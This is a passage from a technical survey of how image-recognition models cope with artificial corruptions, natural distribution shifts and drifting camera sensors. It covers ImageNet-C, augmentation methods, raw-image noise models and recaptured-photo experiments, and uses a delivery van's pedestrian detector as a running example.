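|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
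| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Several of these also serve as stand-ins for sensor faults. Researchers are supposed to use the corruptions only for testing.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the error measure compares each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

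$$CE_c=100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a model that makes half as many errors on every corruption scores 50.

A model that is more accurate on clean images usually makes fewer errors on corrupted ones too, so a lower mCE does not necessarily mean that the model is more robust to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured the increase in errors from clean to corrupted images. ResNet-50, a later standard network than AlexNet, had a lower mCE of 76.7, but by this second measure it seemed slightly less robust. The mCE also weights every corruption equally, so JPEG compression counts as much as fog, whereas the van's firm would want different weights.

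AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and slightly lowered its error on clean images. A year later, DeepAugment lowered the network's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4, and combining the two methods lowered it to 53.6. The starting points differ because the training code differed, so the gains are easier to compare than the scores. A larger network had an mCE of 51.7 when pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, and 44.5 when trained on ImageNet alone with both augmentations.

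These results are old and come from the networks of that period. Augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

### How much the gains depend on resemblance

Researchers knew before AugMix that training on one corruption may not help with another. *VITA* (2022) recounts an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise failed on uniform white noise, although people can't tell the two apart. AugMix therefore excludes every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness changes, and uses no noise or blur.

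Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, doubted that this was enough. A program that superimposes several shifted copies of an image produces something much like motion blur, even though blur is not on its list of operations. In a first test on CIFAR-10, models trained with geometric operations did much better on motion blur than a model trained on clean images, while models trained with colour operations did no better.

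They then measured resemblance directly. For any transformation, they recorded how it changed the features that a trained network computes, averaged over 100 images. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average change, $\bar f_c$, to the closest change among 100,000 random samples *a* of the augmentation:

$$d=\min_a\lVert f(a)-\bar f_c\rVert.$$

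They used the closest sample instead of the average because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

Mintun and colleagues trained a model on each of the 2⁹ = 512 subsets that can be formed from nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models trained on transformations more similar to the corruption generally made fewer errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

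If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, the team built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C, and adjusted them to be equally hard for an ordinary model. The table gives average error rates in per cent, not mCE. Its last two columns give the improvement over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new corruptions |
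|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random square patches, lost seven eighths of its gain. AugMix and DeepAugment lost less than half of theirs, so some methods are much narrower than others. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a broad method is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. But even the best combination helped unevenly, lowering the error by 31 points on one kind of striped noise and by only about 2 on a corruption that scatters sparkles over the image.

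The choice of test corruptions can also change how augmentation methods rank. Without two of the ten new corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have done about as well as ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend reserving some transformations for a final test, as researchers do with data. A firm that trains its van on darkened and blurred pictures could reserve glare for that test.

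### From artificial damage to real shifts

Natural shifts are a harder test than artificial corruptions, and the evidence on them conflicts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that robustness to artificial corruptions seldom carries over to natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's collection process. Models that scored well on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C usually showed no effective robustness on natural-shift datasets.

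*The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes this with new test sets. One contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. Another, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys and other renditions. A third uses images from Google Street View. Models learned to recognise types of business from 200,000 shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and were then tested on shopfronts in France. The table gives error rates in per cent.

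| Training of a ResNet-50 | Artificial blur | Real blur | Renditions | French shopfronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 56.7 |
| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| Both | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | not reported |

Together, the two methods lowered the error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. The comparison is rough because the real photographs cover fewer classes and may be unusual in other ways, but a firm that tests only on artificial blur could overestimate its progress about threefold.

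Augmentation hardly helped with the French shops. The ordinary model's error was 27.2% on North American shopfronts and about twice that on French ones, and DeepAugment raised both slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ in architecture and design, whereas these augmentations mainly change texture.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness may carry over only when the real change looks like the artificial one. This would reconcile the two positions and explain the results on blur and on French shops, although they did not test it on real images. The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears, because an appendix by Taori and colleagues reports that adversarial training, in which a model learns to withstand small worst-case changes to an image's pixels, may be a viable approach for sketches and renditions.

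Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, made the widest comparison. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, which range from simple coloured shapes to tissue images and wildlife photographs. In each dataset they picked an attribute that should not affect the answer, such as colour when the task is to recognise shape, and created three kinds of shift:

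- The attribute is correlated with the answer in training but not in the test.
- Some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- Some values are missing from training altogether.

One of the methods was CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one value of the attribute to another, for example from red shapes to blue ones. It was consistently the best method against misleading correlations, which makes sense because it can supply the combinations that the training data lack. When some values were merely rare, pretraining on ImageNet was best, and CycleGAN and standard augmentations gave smaller gains. Such a network can't learn to produce a value that never occurs in its own training data, so it can't directly help with a new hospital or a new kind of weather.

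Pretraining and augmentation often gave large gains over ordinary training, but the best method changed with the dataset and the shift. Wiles and colleagues see no easy way to choose the best method in advance. The van's firm would have to try several methods on its own data.

### Artificial and real weather

Programs can add rain or fog to a clear photograph, but the result may differ from real weather. Some evidence comes from tests of run-time monitors, which flag unfamiliar images. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) set each monitor to accept 95% of ordinary street scenes, then counted how many altered scenes it also accepted. Their best monitors combined the image encoder of the object detector Grounding DINO with a network that estimates how probable an image's features are.

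These monitors missed at most 2% of images with heavy artificial fog and none with artificial rain, but they missed 34–35% of the scenes with real rain. However, the artificial rain consisted of drops on the lens, while the real scenes showed rain only in the surroundings, so the two differ in more than whether the rain was real. The monitors did worse when the artificial fog was light, missing 36–42% of those images, compared with at most 13% of images of real fog or of night. Another monitor, built on one of the CLIP encoders, missed 67% of the images with light artificial fog but only 3% of those with real snow.

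All these figures measure whether a monitor detects a shift, not how accurately a model works under it. A pedestrian detector might work well in fog that a monitor flags at once, or fail in rain that the monitor misses. The monitor's output and the model's accuracy are probably related, since in a separate test on Indian street scenes Keser and colleagues found that networks outlined objects more accurately in the images that the monitor rated most familiar. Good results with artificial drops on a lens are only weak evidence of how a system will handle rain in the street, so the firm needs real recordings of rain, at least for testing.

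### Stain augmentation for tissue slides

According to Wiles and colleagues, the success of an augmentation depends on how well it approximates the process that produces real images. By this standard, the staining of tissue slides is a very favourable case. Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories add dyes, which usually colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. Hospitals use different equipment, and their slides come out in different shades. Camelyon17, one of the six datasets in the comparison, contains tissue images from several hospitals. WILDS, a set of benchmarks for real shifts, uses it to test whether a tumour detector works on images from a hospital that was not represented in the training data.

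Dye absorbs light according to a simple law. In each colour channel, the fraction of light that passes through the slide is

$$\frac{I}{I_0}=e^{-(c_1s_1+c_2s_2)},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the amounts of the two dyes at that spot and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their known absorption strengths. A camera records three colour channels, which is enough to estimate the two amounts. The program then multiplies each amount by a random factor and computes the new colours. For example, a spot that lets through half the red light would let through a quarter of it with twice as much dye.

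Randomly varying the stain colours in training images works in principle because developers know which factor varies and can calculate its effect. The cells keep their shapes, so the label remains correct, and if the random variation covers the new hospital's staining, the training images already include its shades. Fog is harder to imitate because its effect depends on the distance to every object, which an ordinary photograph does not record, and there is no formula for simulating French architecture.

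The argument for changing the shade of slides rests on the physics of dyes. The comparison by Wiles and colleagues does not test this argument, because none of their 19 methods models dye directly. Hospitals can also differ in their scanners, patients and labelling rules, and changing the shade of a slide does not address those differences.

### When the model must also locate objects

Most of these experiments concern classification, where one label describes the whole picture. The van's network also has to find each pedestrian and draw a box around them. Hofmeijer and colleagues think this is why many classification methods transfer poorly to detection, since a shift can affect a network's ability to recognize objects differently from its ability to locate them.

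In object detection, geometric operations must change the labels as well as the images. If a program mirrors an image 1,000 pixels wide, a box that ran from pixel 100 to pixel 150 has to run from 850 to 900. Rotation makes the labels less exact. If the program rotates an image by 10 degrees and draws a new upright box around the corners of a pedestrian's old one, a box 50 pixels wide and 150 high becomes about 75 pixels wide, although the pedestrian is no wider than before. A detector trained on many such boxes may learn to draw them too large.

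Mixing images also needs new rules for bounding boxes. With mixup, developers usually keep the boxes from both pictures, so a street that contributes 30% of the mixture still has all its pedestrians marked. In AugMix, the chains can shift or rotate the copies before they are superimposed, so a single pedestrian may appear as several faint figures in different places, with one box for all of them. Frequency mixing avoids this because it keeps the phases and therefore the positions of objects.

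A pedestrian 80 metres away occupies a tiny part of the image, so a method that makes a network's features insensitive to overall style may mostly affect how the network represents the road and the sky. Hofmeijer and colleagues therefore favour methods that work on both the whole image and individual objects. One such method compares the detections in an original image with those in its augmented version, and penalises the network if the classes or boxes differ.

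## How the state of a sensor is represented in data

Developers often apply noise, blur and contrast changes to finished pictures. These changes are rough imitations of what happens inside a camera, and the steps that turn light into a stored file show how rough they are.

### From light to pixel values

A lens focuses light from the scene onto the sensor, which is a grid of pixels. During the exposure, photons that hit a pixel release electrons. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same scene give slightly different counts. This variation is called photon noise, or shot noise, and even a perfect sensor would have it. The circuits that measure the electrons' charge add further noise, called read noise. The camera then amplifies the signal by the gain (the ISO setting in photography) and rounds it to a whole number. The result is a raw image, in which each pixel has a value for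 only one colour because it sits behind a red, green or blue filter.

An image processor turns the raw image into a picture for people. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, describe a typical sequence. The processor subtracts the black level (a constant offset), fills in each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours (demosaicing), corrects white balance and colours, sharpens the image, removes noise and applies a tone curve that brightens the shadows. Most cameras then compress the file. In a simplified formula, the stored reading is

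$$x=\Phi\big(Q[\,g\,(e+n)+b\,]\big),\qquad e\sim\mathrm{Poisson}\big(\eta\,t\,(h*L)\big).$$

Here *L* is the light from the scene, *h* the effect of the lens and anything on it, *t* the exposure time, η the share of photons that release an electron, *e* the number of electrons, *n* the read noise, *g* the gain and *b* the black level. *Q* stands for rounding and Φ for processing and compression. The scene enters only through *L*, and the other quantities depend on the sensor and its settings.

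| Sensor state | Effect on the reading | How it drifts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Lens surface | Blocked or scattered light | Spray and mud change it within minutes, scratches over years |
| Focus | Blur | Heat expands the housing, or a knock moves the lens |
| Exposure time and gain | Brightness, motion blur, noise | The automatic control adjusts them from frame to frame |
| Temperature | Electrons released without light, bright specks | It rises during a trip and in summer |
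| Age | Defective pixels, faded colour filters | Slowly, over years |
| Mount | Changed viewpoint, blur from vibration | Screws loosen, or a collision shifts the camera |
| Calibration | Wrong positions calculated from correct pixels | The camera moves and nobody measures its position again |
| Firmware | Colours, sharpness, noise pattern, compression | An update can change a whole fleet overnight |

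Lost calibration is easy to overlook because the pictures still look normal. If the van's camera has turned one degree to the side, the software misplaces a pedestrian 80 metres away by 1.4 metres.

### Noise by day and by night

A pixel that collects *S* electrons on average has a photon noise of $\sqrt S$. Independent noise sources add up in squares, so with a read noise of σ electrons the signal-to-noise ratio is

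$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{S}{\sqrt{S+\sigma^2}}.$$

With a read noise of 5 electrons, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons by day has a signal-to-noise ratio of 10,000/√10,025, or about 100. At night the same pixel may collect 100 electrons, for a ratio of 100/√125, or about 9.

A common shortcut is to take a finished daylight picture and add Gaussian noise of the same strength everywhere. Suppose a white wall is the brightest thing in the picture and a pedestrian's dark coat is a tenth as bright. The gain always makes the wall white, and the tone curve is a square root. The table gives the approximate noise in the finished picture, on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

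| | Electrons by day | Noise by day | Electrons at night | Noise at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White wall | 10,000 | 1.3 | 100 | 14 |
| Dark coat | 1,000 | 1.3 | 10 | 24 |

Noise is nearly uniform in daylight but not at night. Gaussian noise with a strength of 14 would be right for the wall but little more than half as strong as it should be for the coat, and no single value would suit both.

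The added noise would also have the wrong pattern, because it is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas demosaicing and noise removal spread real errors over neighbouring pixels and leave blotches. In *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) also measured row noise, a random offset shared by all pixels in a row, which appears as horizontal stripes. They found that read noise has more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

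### Five ways to represent the state

Developers have five main ways to get sensor states into their data or their model.

| Representation | Procedure | Cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Store the state with each image and include it in coverage counts | Low for settings that the camera reports; people must judge dirt and focus | It adds no images and omits unrecorded states |
| Corruption of finished images | Darken, blur or add noise after processing | Very low; any picture will do | The result may be a picture that no camera could take |
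| Sensor model on raw data | Change light, noise or processing at the stage where the real change occurs | Raw recordings, and calibration for each sensor | Effects that the model leaves out |
| Real captures | Record with varied settings, cameras and lens conditions | High, for recording and labelling | States that nobody recorded |
| Parameters as model input | Give the network the gain, noise level or camera position along with the image | A modified network and reliable readings | Unfamiliar or false values |

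A label such as "night" can be too coarse to reveal a gap in a dataset. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average number of electrons per pixel in the box around each person in AODRaw, a collection of raw photographs that includes low-light scenes. Of the 9,650 boxes in the test images, fewer than 100 averaged below 100 electrons per pixel.

Real captures include every effect of the camera, even those that nobody has identified, but dark pictures are hard to label. Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, had to adjust the processing of each dark test image by hand several times to see the whole scene. Other researchers label a long exposure and reuse the labels for a short one, which works only if nothing moves in between. A finished collection also doesn't include later changes to the camera. The van's firm can smear mud on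 a lens, but it can't photograph anything with a sensor that has aged ten years or with next year's firmware.

### A noise model for raw images

Suppose the firm wants to turn a daytime raw image into one with a hundredth of the light. Dividing every value by 100 turns 10,000 electrons with a noise of 100 into 100 electrons with a noise of 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is still 100, although a real night image would have a ratio of 9, so the program has to add the missing noise. Let *p* be the share of light that remains and μ the original pixel's expected number of electrons. The dark image should have a variance of $p\mu+\sigma^2$, and the scaled original already has $p^2(\mu+\sigma^2)$. At constant gain, the program therefore adds Gaussian noise with variance

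$$p(1-p)\,\mu+(1-p^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

Yoshimura and colleagues derive a general version of this formula that also covers changes in gain. Earlier methods treated the original image as free of noise and added noise with the full variance $p\mu+\sigma^2$. The difference is negligible when the light is reduced to a hundredth. But if the program halves the light on a pixel that collected only 100 electrons, the earlier methods make the noise 19% too strong.

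They apply the same reasoning to blur. Averaging nine pixels of a finished picture reduces independent noise to a third, so artificially blurred pictures look too clean. When a real camera shakes, the light mixes before the sensor adds its noise, so the blur doesn't reduce the noise. Their method therefore restores the noise after blurring.

The model was calibrated using bursts of 100 photographs of a colour chart, taken at several gains. At each gain, a pixel's variance increases linearly with its mean, and the slopes and intercepts of these lines give the noise parameters. The procedure needs no special equipment, but developers have to repeat it for each type of sensor.

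They then trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly taken in ordinary light, and tested it on 2,800 images of very dark or high-contrast scenes, about half of them with strong camera shake. They measured average precision, which penalises both missed people and false alarms. With a very simple image processor, changing colours and blur after processing gave 20.4%. Making such changes before processing gave 43.3%, and correcting the noise as well raised this to 45.3%. Most of the gain came from realistic brightness rather than realistic noise.

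The paper's headline claim of doubled accuracy depends on that simple processor. With an elaborate processor, conventional augmentation reached 46.8%, and the best version of the new method reached 48.3%. Yoshimura and colleagues also tuned the conventional augmentation for the elaborate processor, which probably hurt its results with the simple one. A gain of 1.5 points is the fairer estimate for a firm whose cameras already use an elaborate processor.

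Realistic noise matters more in near darkness, at least for denoising. Wei and colleagues trained a denoising network on artificial noise and tested it on real photographs taken with 1/100 to 1/300 of the reference exposure. The table shows how similar the denoised photographs are to a clean long exposure, in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error.

| Training noise | 1/100 exposure | 1/300 exposure |
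|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise only | 36.1 | 31.0 |
| Gaussian read noise and approximate photon noise | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| Long-tailed read noise and exact photon noise | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| The same with row noise and rounding | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Real pairs of dark and clean photographs | 38.6 | 36.3 |

On the darkest images, training with the full noise model worked as well as training on real pairs, and the squared error was less than a third of that with Gaussian noise alone. The model has changed little since. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021), an extended version, adds a constant colour offset, and *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) still divides noise into photon, read, banding and rounding noise.

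Yoshimura and colleagues nevertheless found that Gaussian noise fitted their sensor well. They examined repeated readings of single pixels, while Wei and colleagues examined whole frames taken in the dark. Both findings may be correct, because if every pixel has Gaussian noise but some pixels are noisier than others, the distribution of noise across the whole frame has long tails.

Pais and colleagues darkened images artificially to test a detector, not to train one. The detector's scores on real photographs hardly changed with the light level. They then darkened images of 500 brightly lit people in steps. Mean average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons the detector found nobody. The two results are compatible because the real photographs include few people in such darkness, and because the darkening test kept the gain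 fixed, whereas a camera would normally raise it.

As a check, they compared the detector's scores on people in real dark photographs with its scores on people in photographs they had darkened to the same light level and gain. The scores were similar, and correcting the noise brought the synthetic scores closer to the real ones than simple division did. Differences remained under strict scoring, which requires almost exact boxes. This may mean that the detector still responds differently to synthetic images, or that annotators draw less accurate boxes in dark photographs.

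All these methods need raw images, and the labelled raw collections that Pais and colleagues cite contain only thousands of images. *RAWild* (2026) describes methods that convert ordinary images into approximate raw ones by reversing each processing step. Oala and colleagues object that the reversal can't be exact because processing destroys information. Raw images from another sensor may still be useful. In *UniISP* (2026), a processing method trained only on Sony images scored 32.1% on Nikon images, 2.1 points below the paper's raw-image baseline.

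### Changing the processing of raw data

Different firmware can produce different pictures from the same raw data. To study this, Oala and colleagues wrote every processing step as an explicit function, so they can replace one step and keep the rest the same. They call a test image physically faithful if the processing model under study could have produced it from raw data. A finished picture with added noise may not meet this condition.

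They collected raw microscope images of blood, for a network that identifies types of white cell, and raw drone images, for a network that outlines cars. They combined three methods of demosaicing, two of sharpening and two of noise removal to process the images in twelve ways. They trained a network on each version and tested it on all twelve. They also tested it on finished images with the ImageNet-C corruptions that most resemble processing effects, applied at medium severity.

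| Average score | Processing as in training | Changed processing | Corrupted finished images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cars, overlap with the true outline | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The gap between the last two columns is hard to interpret because the severity of a corruption is arbitrary, and the paper says that a like-for-like comparison is impossible. For blood cells, none of the three training versions that ranked highest under changed processing was among the top three under corruption. For cars, one version was in both top threes. A firm that selects its network by testing on corrupted pictures may therefore choose the wrong one for a change of firmware. However, small differences decided the blood-cell ranking under changed processing, where the best network averaged 0.83 and the overall average was 0.80.

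Because the functions are differentiable, a program can calculate how a slight change in each setting affects the network's error. Oala and colleagues use this to search for harmful settings, which they call drift forensics. If *V* are the normal images, $\tilde V$ the images under changed settings and *Y* the correct answers, the search minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert V-\tilde V\rVert^2-\mathcal L(\tilde V,Y).$$

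The λ term keeps the changed images close to the normal ones, and the minus sign increases the network's loss. The blood-cell network was most vulnerable to changes in black level and noise removal. In one comparison, a change in blur altered the pixel values almost twice as much as a change in black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller. A smaller visible change can therefore do more harm. With a list of the most harmful settings, the van's firm could tell its camera supplier which ones to leave unchanged in an update.

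The same calculation can adjust the processing to suit the network. For dim blood-cell images, accuracy averaged over the course of training was 0.75 when the processing settings were trained along with the network and 0.54 when they stayed fixed. For dim drone images, both methods gave 0.59. These averages mainly reflect how fast and steadily the network learned, rather than its final accuracy. The adjusted images also contained visible artefacts, which might bother a doctor viewing them.

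Firmware is the only one of the van's sensor states that the method covers. Oala and colleagues list the lens, colour filters, gain and mechanical drift as causes of change that it does not cover.

### Making simulated images resemble a particular camera

Simulated images are often too clean because the rendering software doesn't simulate the camera. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner et al., 2018) adds five effects in the order they occur in a camera: colour fringes from the lens, blur, exposure, noise and a colour shift. The program draws the strength of each effect at random from ranges the researchers chose by trial.

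One study trained car detectors on simulated streets and tested them on KITTI, a set of real driving images from Germany. Adding camera effects to 2,975 images from a simulator modelled on KITTI raised average precision from 54.6% to 61.9%. About 21,000 images without camera effects gave 58.3%, so in this case camera effects helped more than using about seven times as many images. Plain Gaussian noise lowered the score for the large set by 1.3 points but raised it by 2.2 points for images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Colour fringes alone, which few developers would think of first, accounted for 6.5 of the 7.3 points gained on the small set.

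*Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) replaced the hand-chosen ranges with learned ones. For each effect, a small network outputs a strength, and a program applies the effects to a simulated image. A pretrained image network then compares the result with a real image from the target camera, using colour and texture statistics that don't depend on where things are in the image. Training adjusts the strengths until the statistics match as closely as possible. The method requires real images but no labels for them. The table gives average precision for cars after training on 10,000 images from the game.

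| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Without camera effects | 51.0 | 30.1 |
| Effects from hand-chosen ranges | 48.9 | 34.9 |
| Learned effects | 52.7 | 35.5 |

Three networks that redraw whole images in the style of the target camera lowered the score in five of six tests, probably because they also distorted objects in the scene.

The learned strengths vary very little. For KITTI, the exposure shift averages 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so every image receives almost the same correction. The method therefore imitates the average look of one camera in one condition, which helps to close the sim-to-real gap but does little to prepare a model for a sensor that drifts. The learned strengths can also reflect scene content rather than the sensor. Carlson and colleagues suspect that the learned colour shift is stronger for KITTI because its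 images contain more sky.

### Sensor parameters as an input

A network can receive the sensor's state as an input instead of learning to handle every state. Yoshimura and colleagues tried this with a map of the expected noise at each pixel. The map lowered average precision from 45.3% to 40.4% when combined with their augmentation and the simple processor, but raised it slightly, from 32.8% to 33.7%, without any processing.

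Camera position is a more natural candidate, because a driving system needs it to work out where things are. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that plans a car's path. For each pixel, the system estimates the distance to the visible surface and uses the camera's position and angle to calculate a point in space. The network receives these points together with the image. All the training data came from one camera arrangement.

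With test images generated from cameras one metre further along the car's axis, the planned path missed the true one by 6.61 metres on average, compared with 0.49 metres with the original cameras. When the network was given the same shifted images but the old, now incorrect, camera positions, the error fell to 0.51 metres. Nearly all the added error therefore came from camera positions that were correct but unfamiliar to the network. A network can learn to use a parameter only if that parameter varies during training. A loosened mount adds a different risk, because the stored position is then wrong and the network cannot detect this.

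### Lidar and medical scanners

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their echoes, which gives a cloud of points, each with a position and an intensity. Its main variables are the number of beams, the share of pulses that return no echo (dropout) and the intensity scale. Developers can imitate a cheaper lidar with fewer beams by deleting whole rows of points. If the beams are 0.4 degrees apart, about three of them hit a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 80 metres. Halving the number of beams leaves only one or two. Deleting points uniformly at random is the lidar equivalent of adding fixed Gaussian noise, and it doesn't match real dropout, which is more frequent for distant, dark or wet surfaces and where the sensor's cover is dirty.

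In computed tomography (CT), noise depends on the X-ray dose, and cutting the dose to a quarter roughly doubles the noise. The reconstruction software determines the noise pattern, much as demosaicing does in a camera. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), changing the protocol, which includes the timing of the radio pulses, can reverse the contrast, so that fluid is dark in one type of scan and bright in another. Slight random changes in brightness can't imitate this reversal. Image files usually record the scanner and most protocol settings, so labelling scans with this information takes little work. MRI's counterpart to a raw image is the frequency data from which software calculates the picture, and Oala and colleagues mention work that trains on these data directly.

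### Combining sensor states with scene conditions

With the sensor state *S* added to the scene *Z*, the earlier formula for the distribution of images becomes

$$P(X)=\sum_{z,s}P(X\mid Z=z,\,S=s)\,P(Z=z,\,S=s).$$

The last factor is a joint probability because sensor states depend on the scene. Gain rises in the dark, and lenses get dirty on wet roads. A program that samples sensor state and scene independently will produce many sunlit streets with night noise and too few night streets with that noise. The hand-chosen ranges in the KITTI test are a likely example. Carlson and colleagues had selected them on daytime images, and attribute the ranges' failure partly to night scenes making up half of the new simulated images.

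Copying the natural combinations exactly can also leave gaps in the training data. If noise occurs only in night images, the data will not cover a faulty exposure control that produces noise at noon. The firm could draw most examples from the combinations its vans record and reserve a share for faults that may occur in any scene.

The effects of scene and sensor also compound. Suppose dirt blocks half the light. By day, the white wall's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 100 to 71, which is still excellent. At night, the dark coat's ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.9, so the noise is stronger than the signal. A detector might pass tests with a dirty lens by day and a clean lens at night, but miss the pedestrian when the lens is dirty at night.

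## Experiments with varied cameras, mountings and scanners

A sensor model includes only the effects that someone programmed, so researchers have photographed the same pictures many times with a real camera at different settings to capture the rest.

### Photographing ImageNet again

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues set up a screen, a remotely controlled camera and two ceiling lamps in a dark room. They displayed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, and photographed each with the lamps on and off. The collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

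Half of the pictures are for testing. Under each lighting condition, the camera took five photographs of each test picture with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings. The manual settings combine three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). The brightest manual setting gives an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some photographs are nearly black and others nearly white. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

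| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 84.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, a small network | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The figures in the last column are too optimistic because the researchers picked the setting after seeing the test results. The automatic exposure results are surprisingly poor. For three of these four models, they are worse than the average over settings that include nearly black images. Baek and colleagues say this is because automatic exposure is designed for human viewers, but a peculiarity of the set-up could also be responsible.

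They then tested whether training on such photographs helps. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the originals of the 1,000 pictures not reserved for testing. In some runs they replaced half of the training images with photographs from ImageNet-ES, excluding any too distorted to recognise.

| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
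| Originals with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Originals with colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half originals, half photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half photographs, with all the augmentations | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix helped considerably with artificial corruptions but not with real changes in exposure. Training on photographs showed roughly the opposite pattern. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most with corruptions similar to the augmentations used.

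Training on the photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 points, about a sixth of the accuracy gap between the original and recaptured pictures. Even this small gain may overstate the value of varied exposure, because the training and test photographs come from the same screen, room and camera. The network may have improved partly by learning what a photographed screen looks like. A comparison with training on photographs that all had one good exposure would have separated the two effects.

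The experiment also doesn't rule out that digital augmentation helps against sensor changes. In the first table, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did much better under automatic exposure than the plain ResNet-50. However, the paper lists a larger pretraining set for the augmented network, so augmentation may not explain all of the improvement.

Artificial corruptions can also help a developer with time for only a few physical tests choose what to photograph. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, applied 18 of them to each original picture and ranked the pictures by the average probability that a model still gave to the correct class. Across 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of the pictures accounted for 67% of the failures on mildly altered photographs of a screen and 45% of those on photographs of prints. Ranking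 by the model's confidence on the clean picture instead captured 58% and 36%.

### Adjusting the camera instead of the data

If a poor exposure ruins an image, a developer can also try to change the exposure. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a method called Lens that does this during use. The camera photographs the scene with several settings *p*, the model classifies each photograph $x_p$, and Lens keeps the setting for which the model is most confident:

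$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\,\max_c\,P(c\mid x_p).$$

Here $P(c\mid x_p)$ is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. The method needs neither labels nor retraining, and it can choose different settings for different models and scenes.

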